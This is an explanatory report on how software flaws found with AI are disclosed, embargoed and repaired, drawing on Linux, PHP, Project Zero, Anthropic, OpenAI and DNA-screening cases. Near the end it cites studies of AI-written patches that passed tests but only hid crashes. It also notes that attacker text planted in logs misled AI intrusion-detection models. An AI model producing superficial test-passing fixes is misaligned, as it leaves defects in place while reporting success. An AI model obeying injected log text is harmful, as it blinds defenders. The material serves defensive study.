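The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, see such collisions all the time. Their private security list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Many came from people running the same tools on the same code. Because the list was private, they couldn't see that someone else had already reported the flaw, and the maintainers spent their time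 pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

The project therefore told reporters to treat any bug they find with AI as public. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) describes the fuller procedure that Torvalds approved in November. The finder posts the fix and a description of the bug on the public mailing lists without explaining how to exploit it. The finder then sends the maintainers the report and the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, privately with a pointer to the public fix.

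Publishing the fix early also improves it. According to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, other developers' automated systems test many of the fixes on the public lists before anyone merges them. A fix sent privately skips those tests and still has to go to the public lists later. The kernel project usually keeps even bugs that qualify for secrecy private for no more than seven days.

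Leaving out the exploit details will slow some attackers, but those who can work backwards from a patch will start as soon as it appears, before most Linux users have an update to install. The maintainers answer that others probably have the bug already, so secrecy would mostly delay the repair. That is plausible for bugs that several people report on the same day, but less clear for a bug that took one team months of work with an AI model. The case for secrecy depends on how easily others could find the flaw, and the method one person used is only a rough guide to that. A bug that someone finds by hand, for example, may be just as easy for a model to find.

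Figures from elsewhere also suggest that collisions are more common. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme received 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. The chance that a given flaw has a second finder may have risen by less. If people find flaws at random, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so four times as many reports would produce about 16 times as many duplicates. Each flaw would then be about four times as likely to be found again, which is still a large change. Some of Google's duplicates may also be repeated false alarms.

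OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel found 948 flaws that would let a user gain extra privileges, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Maintainers had already patched 61 of them, about 6%, by the time the search finished. TechRadar also says that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. An embargo would have been useless for those, but it might still have helped with many of the rest.

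### The case for shorter and longer embargoes

How much a shorter embargo helps depends on how soon others find the same flaw. Suppose the chance is the same every day, and h is the time by which others have found half of all flaws. The chance that someone else has found a given flaw by day t is then

1 − 0.5^(t/h)

The first row of this table uses the 2017 RAND estimate of 5.7% a year, and the others use invented values of h:

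| Time for others to find half of all flaws | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 30 days | 15% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 day | 99% | Near certain | Near certain |

At the RAND rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 hardly changes the risk. If others find half of all flaws within 30 days, the same cut lowers the chance of a second finder from 88% to 50%. If they find half within a day, the situation the Linux maintainers describe, even a week is too long. Nobody has measured the current rate, and it surely differs between flaws. A second finder may be another honest researcher, so these figures overstate the chance that an attacker knows.

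A shorter deadline also does harm when a vendor misses it, because the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that vendors working to a 90-day deadline fix 100 flaws on day 80. The flaws are unfixed but secret for a combined 8,000 days. Under a 30-day deadline, vendors fix 80 of them on day 28 but still need 80 days for the other 20. The flaws are then unfixed and secret for a combined 2,840 days, and unfixed and public for another 1,000.

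The shorter deadline reduces the total danger only if a day when the flaw is public is less than about five times as dangerous as a day when it is secret. If vendors meet the deadline for only half of the flaws, that limit falls to about twice as dangerous. When rediscovery is rare, the ratio is probably far higher, because publication tells attackers about a flaw they would otherwise not have known. A 30-day deadline is therefore justified only if rediscovery is frequent and vendors can meet the deadline.

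Vendors told Project Zero they doubted they could meet a 30-day deadline, at least right away. They warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, could push them to repair Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious flaws reported by others, and might lead some vendors to stop trying. Project Zero responded by delaying the change until 2028. Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but told Infosecurity Magazine that the alternative "was letting attackers set the deadline".

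Volunteers have the strongest complaint. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic replies that AI can now help write fixes as well as find flaws. It promises to include a patch with its reports where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. That should help, but someone still has to check each patch. By early November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported.

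Calif reported its PHP finding on 11 August, and the PHP team planned to publish the fix on 22 October, 72 days later. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the details public on 10 September, about six weeks before most of the web had a fix. Even with Anthropic's extra 14 days, the details would have come out before the fix. Anthropic's exception for complex repairs might have applied, since the fix changed nearly 200 files, but such exceptions depend on the finder's judgement.

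Some evidence suggests that deadlines make vendors faster, since many seem to work to the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day limit. But a deadline works only if vendors believe it will be enforced. In June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic is now giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that have passed the old deadline. The extension may be kinder to overloaded volunteers, but it makes a strict 30-day limit in 2027 less credible.

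### Who gets an early warning

A maintainer often can't protect users alone, because other companies have to put the fix into their own products. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* describes a private mailing list, linux-distros, where the groups that package Linux for users coordinate. Members can prepare updates before attackers read the announcement on a related public list, oss-security.

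Each extra recipient may leak the secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. The PHP embargo broke down partly because one supplier published repaired software hours early. But telling only a few leaves many people unprepared. Cloudflare had filters in place before the PHP announcement, while customers of some firewall makers were still waiting to hear whether their devices were affected.

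A finder can also announce that a flaw exists without saying what it is. Willis (2025) describes a trial in which Project Zero, within about a week of telling the vendor, names the affected product, the date of its report and the deadline. A company that builds that product into its own could then ask the vendor about a fix and plan for one. Bruce Schneier said he had mixed feelings about the idea (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025). One drawback now is that people with AI models could learn from an announcement which product to search.

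### What restricted programmes protect

Project Glasswing gives early warning on a larger scale, because its members can search for flaws themselves. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. These are the company's own figures, drawn from a survey of some partners, and they don't show how many flaws were fixed. Still, when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used product, all the product's customers benefit, including those outside the programme.

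At first, Project Glasswing partners had to keep their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says Anthropic dropped this requirement after critics warned it could leave smaller organisations exposed. Partners may now share what they find if they follow responsible disclosure practices. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been privately pressing for this change because most of them were outside the programme.

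In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels of access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), open-source maintainers, smaller security firms and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first level, which lets them look for and confirm vulnerabilities. The second adds simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. The third is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

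The levels differ greatly in practice. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each. Its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts for ordinary users. The model completed four attempts at the first level of the programme and 34 at the second. The test measured whole attack operations, so it doesn't show that first-level members are worse at finding flaws in their own code.

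Small maintainers can therefore get a powerful model, which now answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't give them more time. A volunteer with two free evenings a week may gain little from a tool that finds another hundred flaws, whereas a large company can assign a team to them.

A hospital in a poorer country may run the same software as one in London, but its government may have no one in an early-warning group and few specialists to act on a warning. Because the US government has a role in approving members for the most sensitive work, access could also depend on diplomatic relations. A national response team could pass warnings on if someone includes it and the warnings arrive in time to be useful.

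Owners of old equipment may get nothing from an embargo, because nobody is preparing a fix for them. AI-found bugs can also lead maintainers to drop the support that remains. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes a proposal to remove nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for decades-old hardware, partly because bug reports had made it too much work to keep. The Linux maintainers also say that flaws in drivers for very old hardware need not be reported privately. A warning helps these owners if it tells them to disconnect or replace a device. Publication can prompt them to do that, as it did for the French refrigeration controllers, but it also exposes those who never see the warning.

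### Reports to governments

Governments want early warning too, and some also want to use the flaws themselves. Their reporting rules differ mainly in whether a company has to report every flaw or only those that attackers are already using.

The European Union chose the narrower duty: since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team through a platform that ENISA runs. The duty also covers products that went on sale before the rest of the Act applies.

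Mayoral-Vilches notes that a newly discovered flaw generally doesn't have to be reported. This keeps most unpatched flaws out of the system, but it also means the authorities hear only after an attack has begun. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company sells AI security tools, predicts that the timetable may be too slow for automated attacks. In the PaperCut campaign, agents broke into 78 organisations in their first hour, which supports his prediction.

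China's rule goes much further. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Researchers may not normally publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, and they may not give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later in 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found Log4Shell and told the library's maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

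The Chinese rule could help the government warn critical industries early. But 48 hours is rarely enough to write a fix, so the ministry can learn of many flaws while every user is still vulnerable. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had contributed to greater use of zero-days by attackers based in China. The public evidence doesn't show how often reports under the rule have led to attacks.

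In July 2026, the United States opened a channel for reporting flaws found with AI, a month after an executive order created it, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*. A central clearinghouse like this could spot when several people report the same flaw, which would spare maintainers some duplicate reports like those that overwhelmed the Linux list.

When a US agency finds a flaw itself, a separate procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs whether to tell the vendor. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, representatives of several agencies weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. If they keep a flaw secret, they have to reconsider every year. The charter allows exceptions, including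 for flaws that a partner supplied under an agreement restricting disclosure.

More frequent rediscovery weakens the argument for keeping a flaw secret. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within five years is about 25%. That chance rises to about 67% at 20% a year, the top of the other 2017 estimate, and to about 97% if others find half of all flaws within a year. An agency that bases its decisions on the older estimates may therefore be keeping flaws secret that rival governments or criminals already know about.

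### The danger of a central store

The flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya came from such a collection. The US National Security Agency had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after the agency warned the company, but many computers still lacked the fix when the attacks came.

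AI companies now hold their own large collections of unpatched flaws. On 2 November, most of the findings that Anthropic (2026) had reported to 680 projects still had no known patch. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers, so as many as 4,000 confirmed flaws may still have been unreported. The true number is probably lower, because some findings turn out to be duplicates. Anthropic publishes only hashes of the secret findings, which don't help an attacker, but the full reports have to exist somewhere.

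Keeping flaws together makes a single theft more damaging, though it doesn't necessarily make the loss of any one flaw more likely. If a store of 4,000 flaws has a 1% chance of theft each year, the expected loss is 40 flaws a year, the same as if 100 groups each held 40 flaws at the same risk. But a thief who breaks into the single store gets all 4,000 at once, and hundreds of projects would then need emergency fixes in the same week. A well-funded company may guard its store better than 100 small groups would, but its store is also a more attractive target.

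Shorter embargoes make these stores smaller. A company that reports 100 flaws a week and keeps each one secret for 90 days holds nearly 1,300 at any time, compared with about 430 if it keeps them secret for 30 days. This is an advantage if vendors have fixed the flaws by then, but publishing unfixed flaws gives attackers the same information a thief would have taken.

### Telling DNA suppliers

The Microsoft scientists who found the blind spot in DNA screening had to make the same decisions with no established custom to follow. They say in a Microsoft Research podcast that the first patch, for redesigned versions of ricin, took only a week or two on the major screening platforms. They then widened the study to 72 proteins and kept it among a small group. In about July 2024, some nine months after the discovery, they told suppliers more broadly through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium,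 which has more than 40 members. They published a preprint in December.

That embargo lasted far longer than 90 days, and others could have rediscovered the flaw because the scientists had used open-source tools. The group responded by bringing in people who could have repeated the work within a few hours. As Jake Beal of RTX BBN told Microsoft, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". A long embargo was also easier to justify than one for a software flaw, because an attacker would still have had to make a working toxin. But the consortium's members are a small share of the world's suppliers, so private notice through it could not reach most of the others.

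Deciding what to publish was harder than it is for most software flaws. Once everyone has installed a patch, the details of the old flaw are mostly harmless. Details of a redesigned toxin could still help someone who orders from a supplier that doesn't screen, or who makes DNA without a supplier. But people who build screening tools need data to test them, and the reviewers at *Science* wanted some of the details the scientists had left out.

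The solution was to publish the paper and place the most sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, describes three tiers of material. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences. The middle tier also shows whether the screening tools caught each sequence, which would save a malicious user from testing them. The highest contains the code for the whole process.

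Applicants generally need a reason for wanting the data and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells those it rejects why, so that they can correct a mistake. Unlike a software embargo, the arrangement has no end date, because the material may remain useful to an attacker while some suppliers don't screen. Bruce Wittmann, who made the discovery with Eric Horvitz, says that deciding what to publish and how took one and a half to two years, many times longer than the first patch took. Alexanian hopes to set up a standing route through which AI developers, before they publish, can warn the people who need to respond, so that the next group doesn't have to invent one.

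## Which repair and containment practices reduce the exposure

Reporting a flaw to the right people protects nobody until someone fixes it or limits what an attacker can do with it. Defenders can reduce the number of flaws, write and install fixes faster, or make each successful attack less damaging. The measures with the best evidence mostly predate AI that finds flaws. Even automatic updates are too slow to stop an attacker who strikes within hours of a patch's release.

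Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures. A strong grade requires a measured gain in security from large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years. A moderate grade requires a measured result on real software. Evidence is graded weak if it is only a vendor's claim or expert advice whose effect nobody has measured.

| What the measure changes | Strong or moderate evidence | Weak evidence |
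|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | Memory-safe languages (strong); removing unneeded code; scanning one's own code | Mathematical proofs written with AI |
| Speed of fixes | AI-written patches with human review; automatic updates of shared libraries | Requiring proof with each report; automatic checking of patches |
| Speed of installation | Updating by default | None graded |
| Damage per attack | Dividing software into isolated parts | Giving accounts minimal access; isolating systems that get no patches; independent versions of a program; AI that detects intruders |
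| Who has capable models | None graded | Access controls |

A weak grade means that nobody has shown the measure works, not that it fails. Nobody has tested any of the 15 measures against attackers who use AI, so even the strong grade describes success against earlier attackers.

### Fewer flaws

Using a memory-safe language is the only practice graded strong. In an older language such as C, a forgotten length check can let a program overwrite its own memory, which an attacker may use to take control. Rust, a newer language, makes most such checks automatically. If Tallow's maintainer had written the library in Rust, a malicious file would probably have crashed it at worst.

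The grade is based on Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of all flaws to below 20% in six years as Google moved new code to memory-safe languages. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the smaller share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common. The measurements are Google's own, but the decline continued for several years.

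*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code, but the true difference is probably very large.

Android's developers caught the Rust flaw before release. It would have been harmless on many devices because Android's memory manager puts off-limits areas around large blocks of memory. Writing safer code in Rust didn't slow the developers down. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

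Memory-safe languages do little to stop a billing system from showing one customer another's invoice. They also don't fix existing C code unless it is rewritten, and AI has so far translated only programs of a few thousand lines into safe Rust. Although adopting these languages is the best-supported measure, it therefore can't fix most of the severe, decade-old flaws that people are now finding.

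Owners of old code can remove the parts they don't need. In one study, building versions of an operating system's core for particular uses cut the code exposed to attack by 50% to 85%. Anthropic reports using its model to remove a fifth of the code that an outsider could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote-access program. Removed code doesn't need patching, but someone has to check first that no user depends on it.

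A mathematical proof can rule out a class of failure. Anthropic reports AI-assisted proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries cannot crash on inputs up to a set size. The proofs don't rule out crashes on larger inputs, which an attacker could send.

### Repairs written by AI

The US defence research agency DARPA tested AI-written repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Ramachandran and colleagues report that systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code, found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those they found, at an average of $152 a task. The systems therefore patched about 58% of all the planted flaws (0.86 × 0.68).

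Two AI companies have reported repairs to real software. Google's agent CodeMender writes fixes for open-source projects. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, which the company built to continuously find, test and repair flaws in its own systems.

| System | Result | Who measured it | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | 86% of planted flaws found, 68% of those patched | DARPA, which ran the contest | Flaws that nobody planted |
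| CodeMender | 72 security fixes contributed by October 2025 | Google, which built it | How many repairs it attempted |
| Defense Factory | 0.53% of fixes undone | OpenAI, which built and uses it | Whether the remaining fixes removed the flaw |

OpenAI's 0.53% is less reassuring than it looks because engineers undo a fix when they notice that it has broken something, and a fix that leaves the flaw in place may break nothing. Ramachandran and colleagues cite a study in which expert reviewers found that many AI-written patches passed their tests but only guarded the spot where the program had crashed, or hid the corrupted data. An attacker could still reach the same defect by another route. Lbath and colleagues therefore seem generous in rating the Defense Factory's patches as expert work largely because engineers rarely undid them.

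The Defense Factory also started with far more staff than most organisations have. OpenAI assigned over 250 people to an emergency effort that closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on its first day. OpenAI's agents reproduce flaws in temporary copies of its services and test each patch there, and people review the consequential changes. About 37% of the reported findings were duplicates, and the agents could reproduce only 19.5% of findings in a running system. A volunteer project would have to sort through similar findings with far fewer people.

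On current evidence, AI-written patches work best when a person reviews them. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, although they had fixed only 24% of all the flaws it reported. Including a patch may make maintainers more likely to fix a flaw, or the programme may have written patches mainly for the easier flaws. Maintainers also merged every Linux fix submitted from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing repairs to older versions. Adapting a repair is a narrower task than devising one, but it could help owners who can't move to the newest release.

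After a library's maintainer releases a fix, other developers still have to move their products to the new version, which adds to the delay. An automated tool can propose the change and run the product's tests on it. In one study, projects accepted 65% of such security updates, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. If the company that had copied Tallow into its document product had used such a tool, the hospital might have waited days for an update instead of seven weeks. The tool would have worked only if the company had a record of the libraries in its product.

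### Faster installation

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues tracked patches for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs on 8.4 million Windows computers. For the median flaw, it took 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable computers. When an exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch.

Programs that updated themselves silently did better. They reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates, according to the figures in Lbath and colleagues. If the share still exposed keeps halving at a steady rate, then after t days it is

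share still exposed = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the time the patch takes to reach half of the computers.

| Time since the patch | Still exposed with silent updates | Still exposed with manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 7 days | 84% | 89% |
| 30 days | 46% | 60% |
| 90 days | 10% | 22% |

Automatic updating alone barely helps against an attacker like the one in the PaperCut campaign, whose agents controlled a real server within four hours of starting work. To leave only 10% of computers exposed after a day, a patch would have to reach half of them in about seven hours. Automatic updates help much more against attackers who arrive a month or more later. Many attackers do, because old flaws still work on machines that nobody has updated.

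The calculation may underestimate patching in the first week, since Nappa and colleagues found that patching is generally fastest at the start. Their data is also more than a decade old, and a modern browser may update much faster. But servers and factory controllers are harder to update than desktop programs, so the figures may overestimate how quickly they are patched.

A computer can also stay exposed after its owner installs an update, because it may hold several copies of the same code. A printer driver, for example, may install its own old copy of Adobe Reader for reading the manual. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days and as many as 118 days apart, which gave attackers time to study the first patch and attack the program that was still unpatched.

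Hosted products, such as Copilot, avoid these installation problems. OpenAI's models found zero-days in Artifactory, a program that companies use to store software packages. Its maker, JFrog, protected its cloud customers itself, but customers who ran their own copies had to upgrade them.

### What fast updating costs

A company that can update millions of computers at once can also break them with one faulty update, as CrowdStrike did in 2024. Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict between patching quickly, to give attackers less time, and avoiding updates that break other software.

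Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is faulty, but it delays the fix for most customers. Suppose a vendor has 10 million customers' machines to update, and it updates 1% of them and waits six hours before updating the rest. If the update makes machines crash, it crashes 100,000 of them instead of 10 million. If the update is sound, the other 99% stay exposed for six more hours, which matters little for most flaws but a great deal for one that attackers are already using. The vendor could shorten the wait for such flaws and accept a higher risk of an outage.

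Attackers who control the source of automatic updates can also use them to reach every user. The security firm Koi describes a group that spent seven years building trust in its browser extensions, then used silent updates to turn some into spyware. Five of its extensions had about 4 million users. As with the malicious LiteLLM releases, the people who got the new version first were in the most danger. Checking who produced a release and requiring more than one person to approve it make this kind of attack harder without slowing installation much.

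Some systems never receive updates. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, lists machines that staff have forgotten, products whose makers have closed, and medical devices that regulations make hard to change. The owners of these systems have to rely on measures that don't require a patch.

Turning the system off is the surest of these measures, but it harms the people who depend on it. For a service whose losses its owner can count in money, disconnecting for a day makes sense if

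chance of a successful attack that day × cost of the attack > cost of a day offline

If an attack would cost $2 million and a day offline costs $50,000, the owner should disconnect when the chance of an attack that day exceeds 2.5%. Disconnecting may be easy to justify for a museum's ticket-booking website, but it may not be for a hospital's record system, because doctors who can't see a patient's allergies may make dangerous mistakes.

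### Filters, isolation and recovery

A filter can let a service stay online while its owner waits for a fix. It sits in front of the server and rejects requests that look like a known attack. A company such as Cloudflare can protect many customers within minutes by adding one rule. In the PHP case, Tom's Hardware guessed that filters had slowed attackers, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

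Filters are weakest when attackers can vary an attack without changing the flaw it uses. In December 2025, attackers began using a flaw called React2Shell in React, a popular framework for building websites. Within two weeks, the Zero Day Initiative had counted 145 distinct exploits, The Stack reported, and Microsoft was still working on stronger protection. A rule that blocked 140 of those exploits would still let in an attacker who used one of the other five. A filter therefore gives the owner more time to install the repair but can't replace it.

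Isolation limits what an attacker gains by getting in. Before 2018, Chrome could load pages from different websites in the same process, so a malicious page that took over the process might read data from a bank's page open in another tab. Chrome's Site Isolation feature puts different sites in separate processes, and the operating system stops one from reading another's memory. It protects against 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site reach another's data. Reports of such flaws then fell from nine to two in six months. Google, Chrome's developer, made the measurement, and the counts are small enough that some of the drop may be chance.

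Isolation works against flaws nobody has found yet, but engineers have to design the boundary for each program, which is slow work in old software. Network owners can similarly limit each account and machine to the access it needs. For example, a print server is less useful to an attacker if it can't administer the rest of the network. Practitioners widely recommend this, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much it helps. They also found no measurement of how much it helps to isolate equipment that can't be patched, although disconnecting refrigeration controllers in France clearly made them harder to reach.

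Running several independent versions of a program is meant to prevent common-cause failures. If three versions process the same file and one disagrees with the others, the system can reject that version's answer. AI could make the extra versions cheap, but versions written by similar models may contain the same mistakes. On one benchmark, three AI-written versions achieved only 43% of the gain that independent versions would have given.

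AI can also help staff notice intruders sooner. One vendor reports that 80% of its system's alerts over 120 days were correct, but that figure doesn't count attacks the system missed. In one test scenario, AI systems that sorted alerts missed at least 40% of those caused by attacks. Attackers can also write text into the logs that such a system reads. In another study, this misled a model, much as a hidden instruction in an email can mislead an AI assistant.

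Rehearsed recovery prepares an organisation for attacks that get through its defences. Staff keep backups that an intruder can't reach, then practise rebuilding from them. If a company has to restore 600 computers and can do 40 a day, recovery takes 15 days. Staff might discover in a rehearsal that restoring the payroll system first would prevent most of the hardship, or that the passwords for the backups are on a server that would itself be down. Faster recovery also limits how far an attack spreads, as in Faghani's model. Lbath and colleagues don't grade recovery. Its value depends on the harm being reversible, so it helps much more with a wiped laptop than with spoiled medicine.

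### Restricting access to capable models

Governments and companies could also try to keep capable models away from attackers. The Center for AI Safety essay proposes withholding advances in finding bugs until developers have applied them privately to widely used software and owners have installed the resulting patches. That would give defenders the full benefit of searching first.

Restricting a model gives limited time for repairs, because comparable open-weight models have followed restricted ones within four to fourteen months. The short end is about 120 days. If a vendor needs 100 days to write a fix, which is typical for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, owners have 20 days left to install it. At the rates measured on Windows computers, about 60% would still be exposed after those 20 days with silent updates and 71% with manual ones. A four-month restriction can protect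 software whose owners repair and update it quickly, but not most of the software the essay recommends patching first.

Restrictions also exclude defenders. OpenAI reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model, to build a laboratory for automated testing in less than a day. The firm estimates that doing this by hand would take at least several weeks. Trail of Bits is a partner in OpenAI's programme, but if its estimate is even roughly right, a small firm without access to the model loses a great deal of time. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies that decide the price, who gets access and what outsiders may inspect.

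Companies have introduced identity checks for their most capable cyber models, but nobody has measured the effect on misuse. The checks may still prevent attacks, which would be hard to count. A fair test would compare how often attackers use restricted models and similarly capable open ones. The known cases are consistent with some attackers using open models instead, since the PaperCut attacker's agents and the agent that Unit 42 found both ran mainly on DeepSeek models, which anyone can download.

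OpenAI says that nobody can rely on vetted access alone. The case for restricting a model is therefore strongest when the restriction is temporary and the people who can repair important code get access first. A longer restriction on one company's model provides little protection once an equivalent is free to download, and it still keeps excluded defenders from using the model.

### Who pays for maintenance

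Almost all of these measures need people to carry them out, and the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The shortage gets worse as flaws become easier to find. Pesoli and colleagues divide the effort of repairing a flaw into finding it, confirming it, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing the fix. AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws the most, while maintainers still do much of the reviewing and releasing.

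Suppose, hypothetically, that finding and confirming a flaw costs $1,000 and the maintainers' work on it costs $1,500. If AI cuts the cost of finding and confirming the flaw to $100, the total falls from $2,500 to $1,600, but the maintainers' share rises from 60% to 94%. If people then report five times as many flaws because finding them is cheaper, the maintainers need five times as much money or time, which cheaper discovery does not provide.

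The cost of repairing PHP is small when divided among everyone who benefits. One cent a year from each of the 119 million PHP services that Censys counted would raise $1.19 million, enough for about eight full-time developers at $150,000 each. But owners get the same repairs whether or not they pay, so most have little reason to contribute, and collecting each cent would cost more than a cent. It would be easier to ask the companies that build PHP into expensive products or host thousands of sites on it.

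Some money already goes into maintenance, though not always to the people who write the original code. Ubuntu Pro and Zend sell extended support for old versions of PHP. Their customers got a repair without rewriting their websites, while other website owners had to find a free repair or upgrade. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on reviewing reports, writing patches and adapting them to old versions than on finding more flaws. They present this as their own deduction, but it fits the evidence that maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws that people report to them in bulk.

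In 2024, PHP's developers couldn't agree on how to repair a weakness, and more money would not necessarily have fixed it. Paid staff could have built and tested the competing repairs, which part-time contractors had little time to do, but someone would still have had to choose one.
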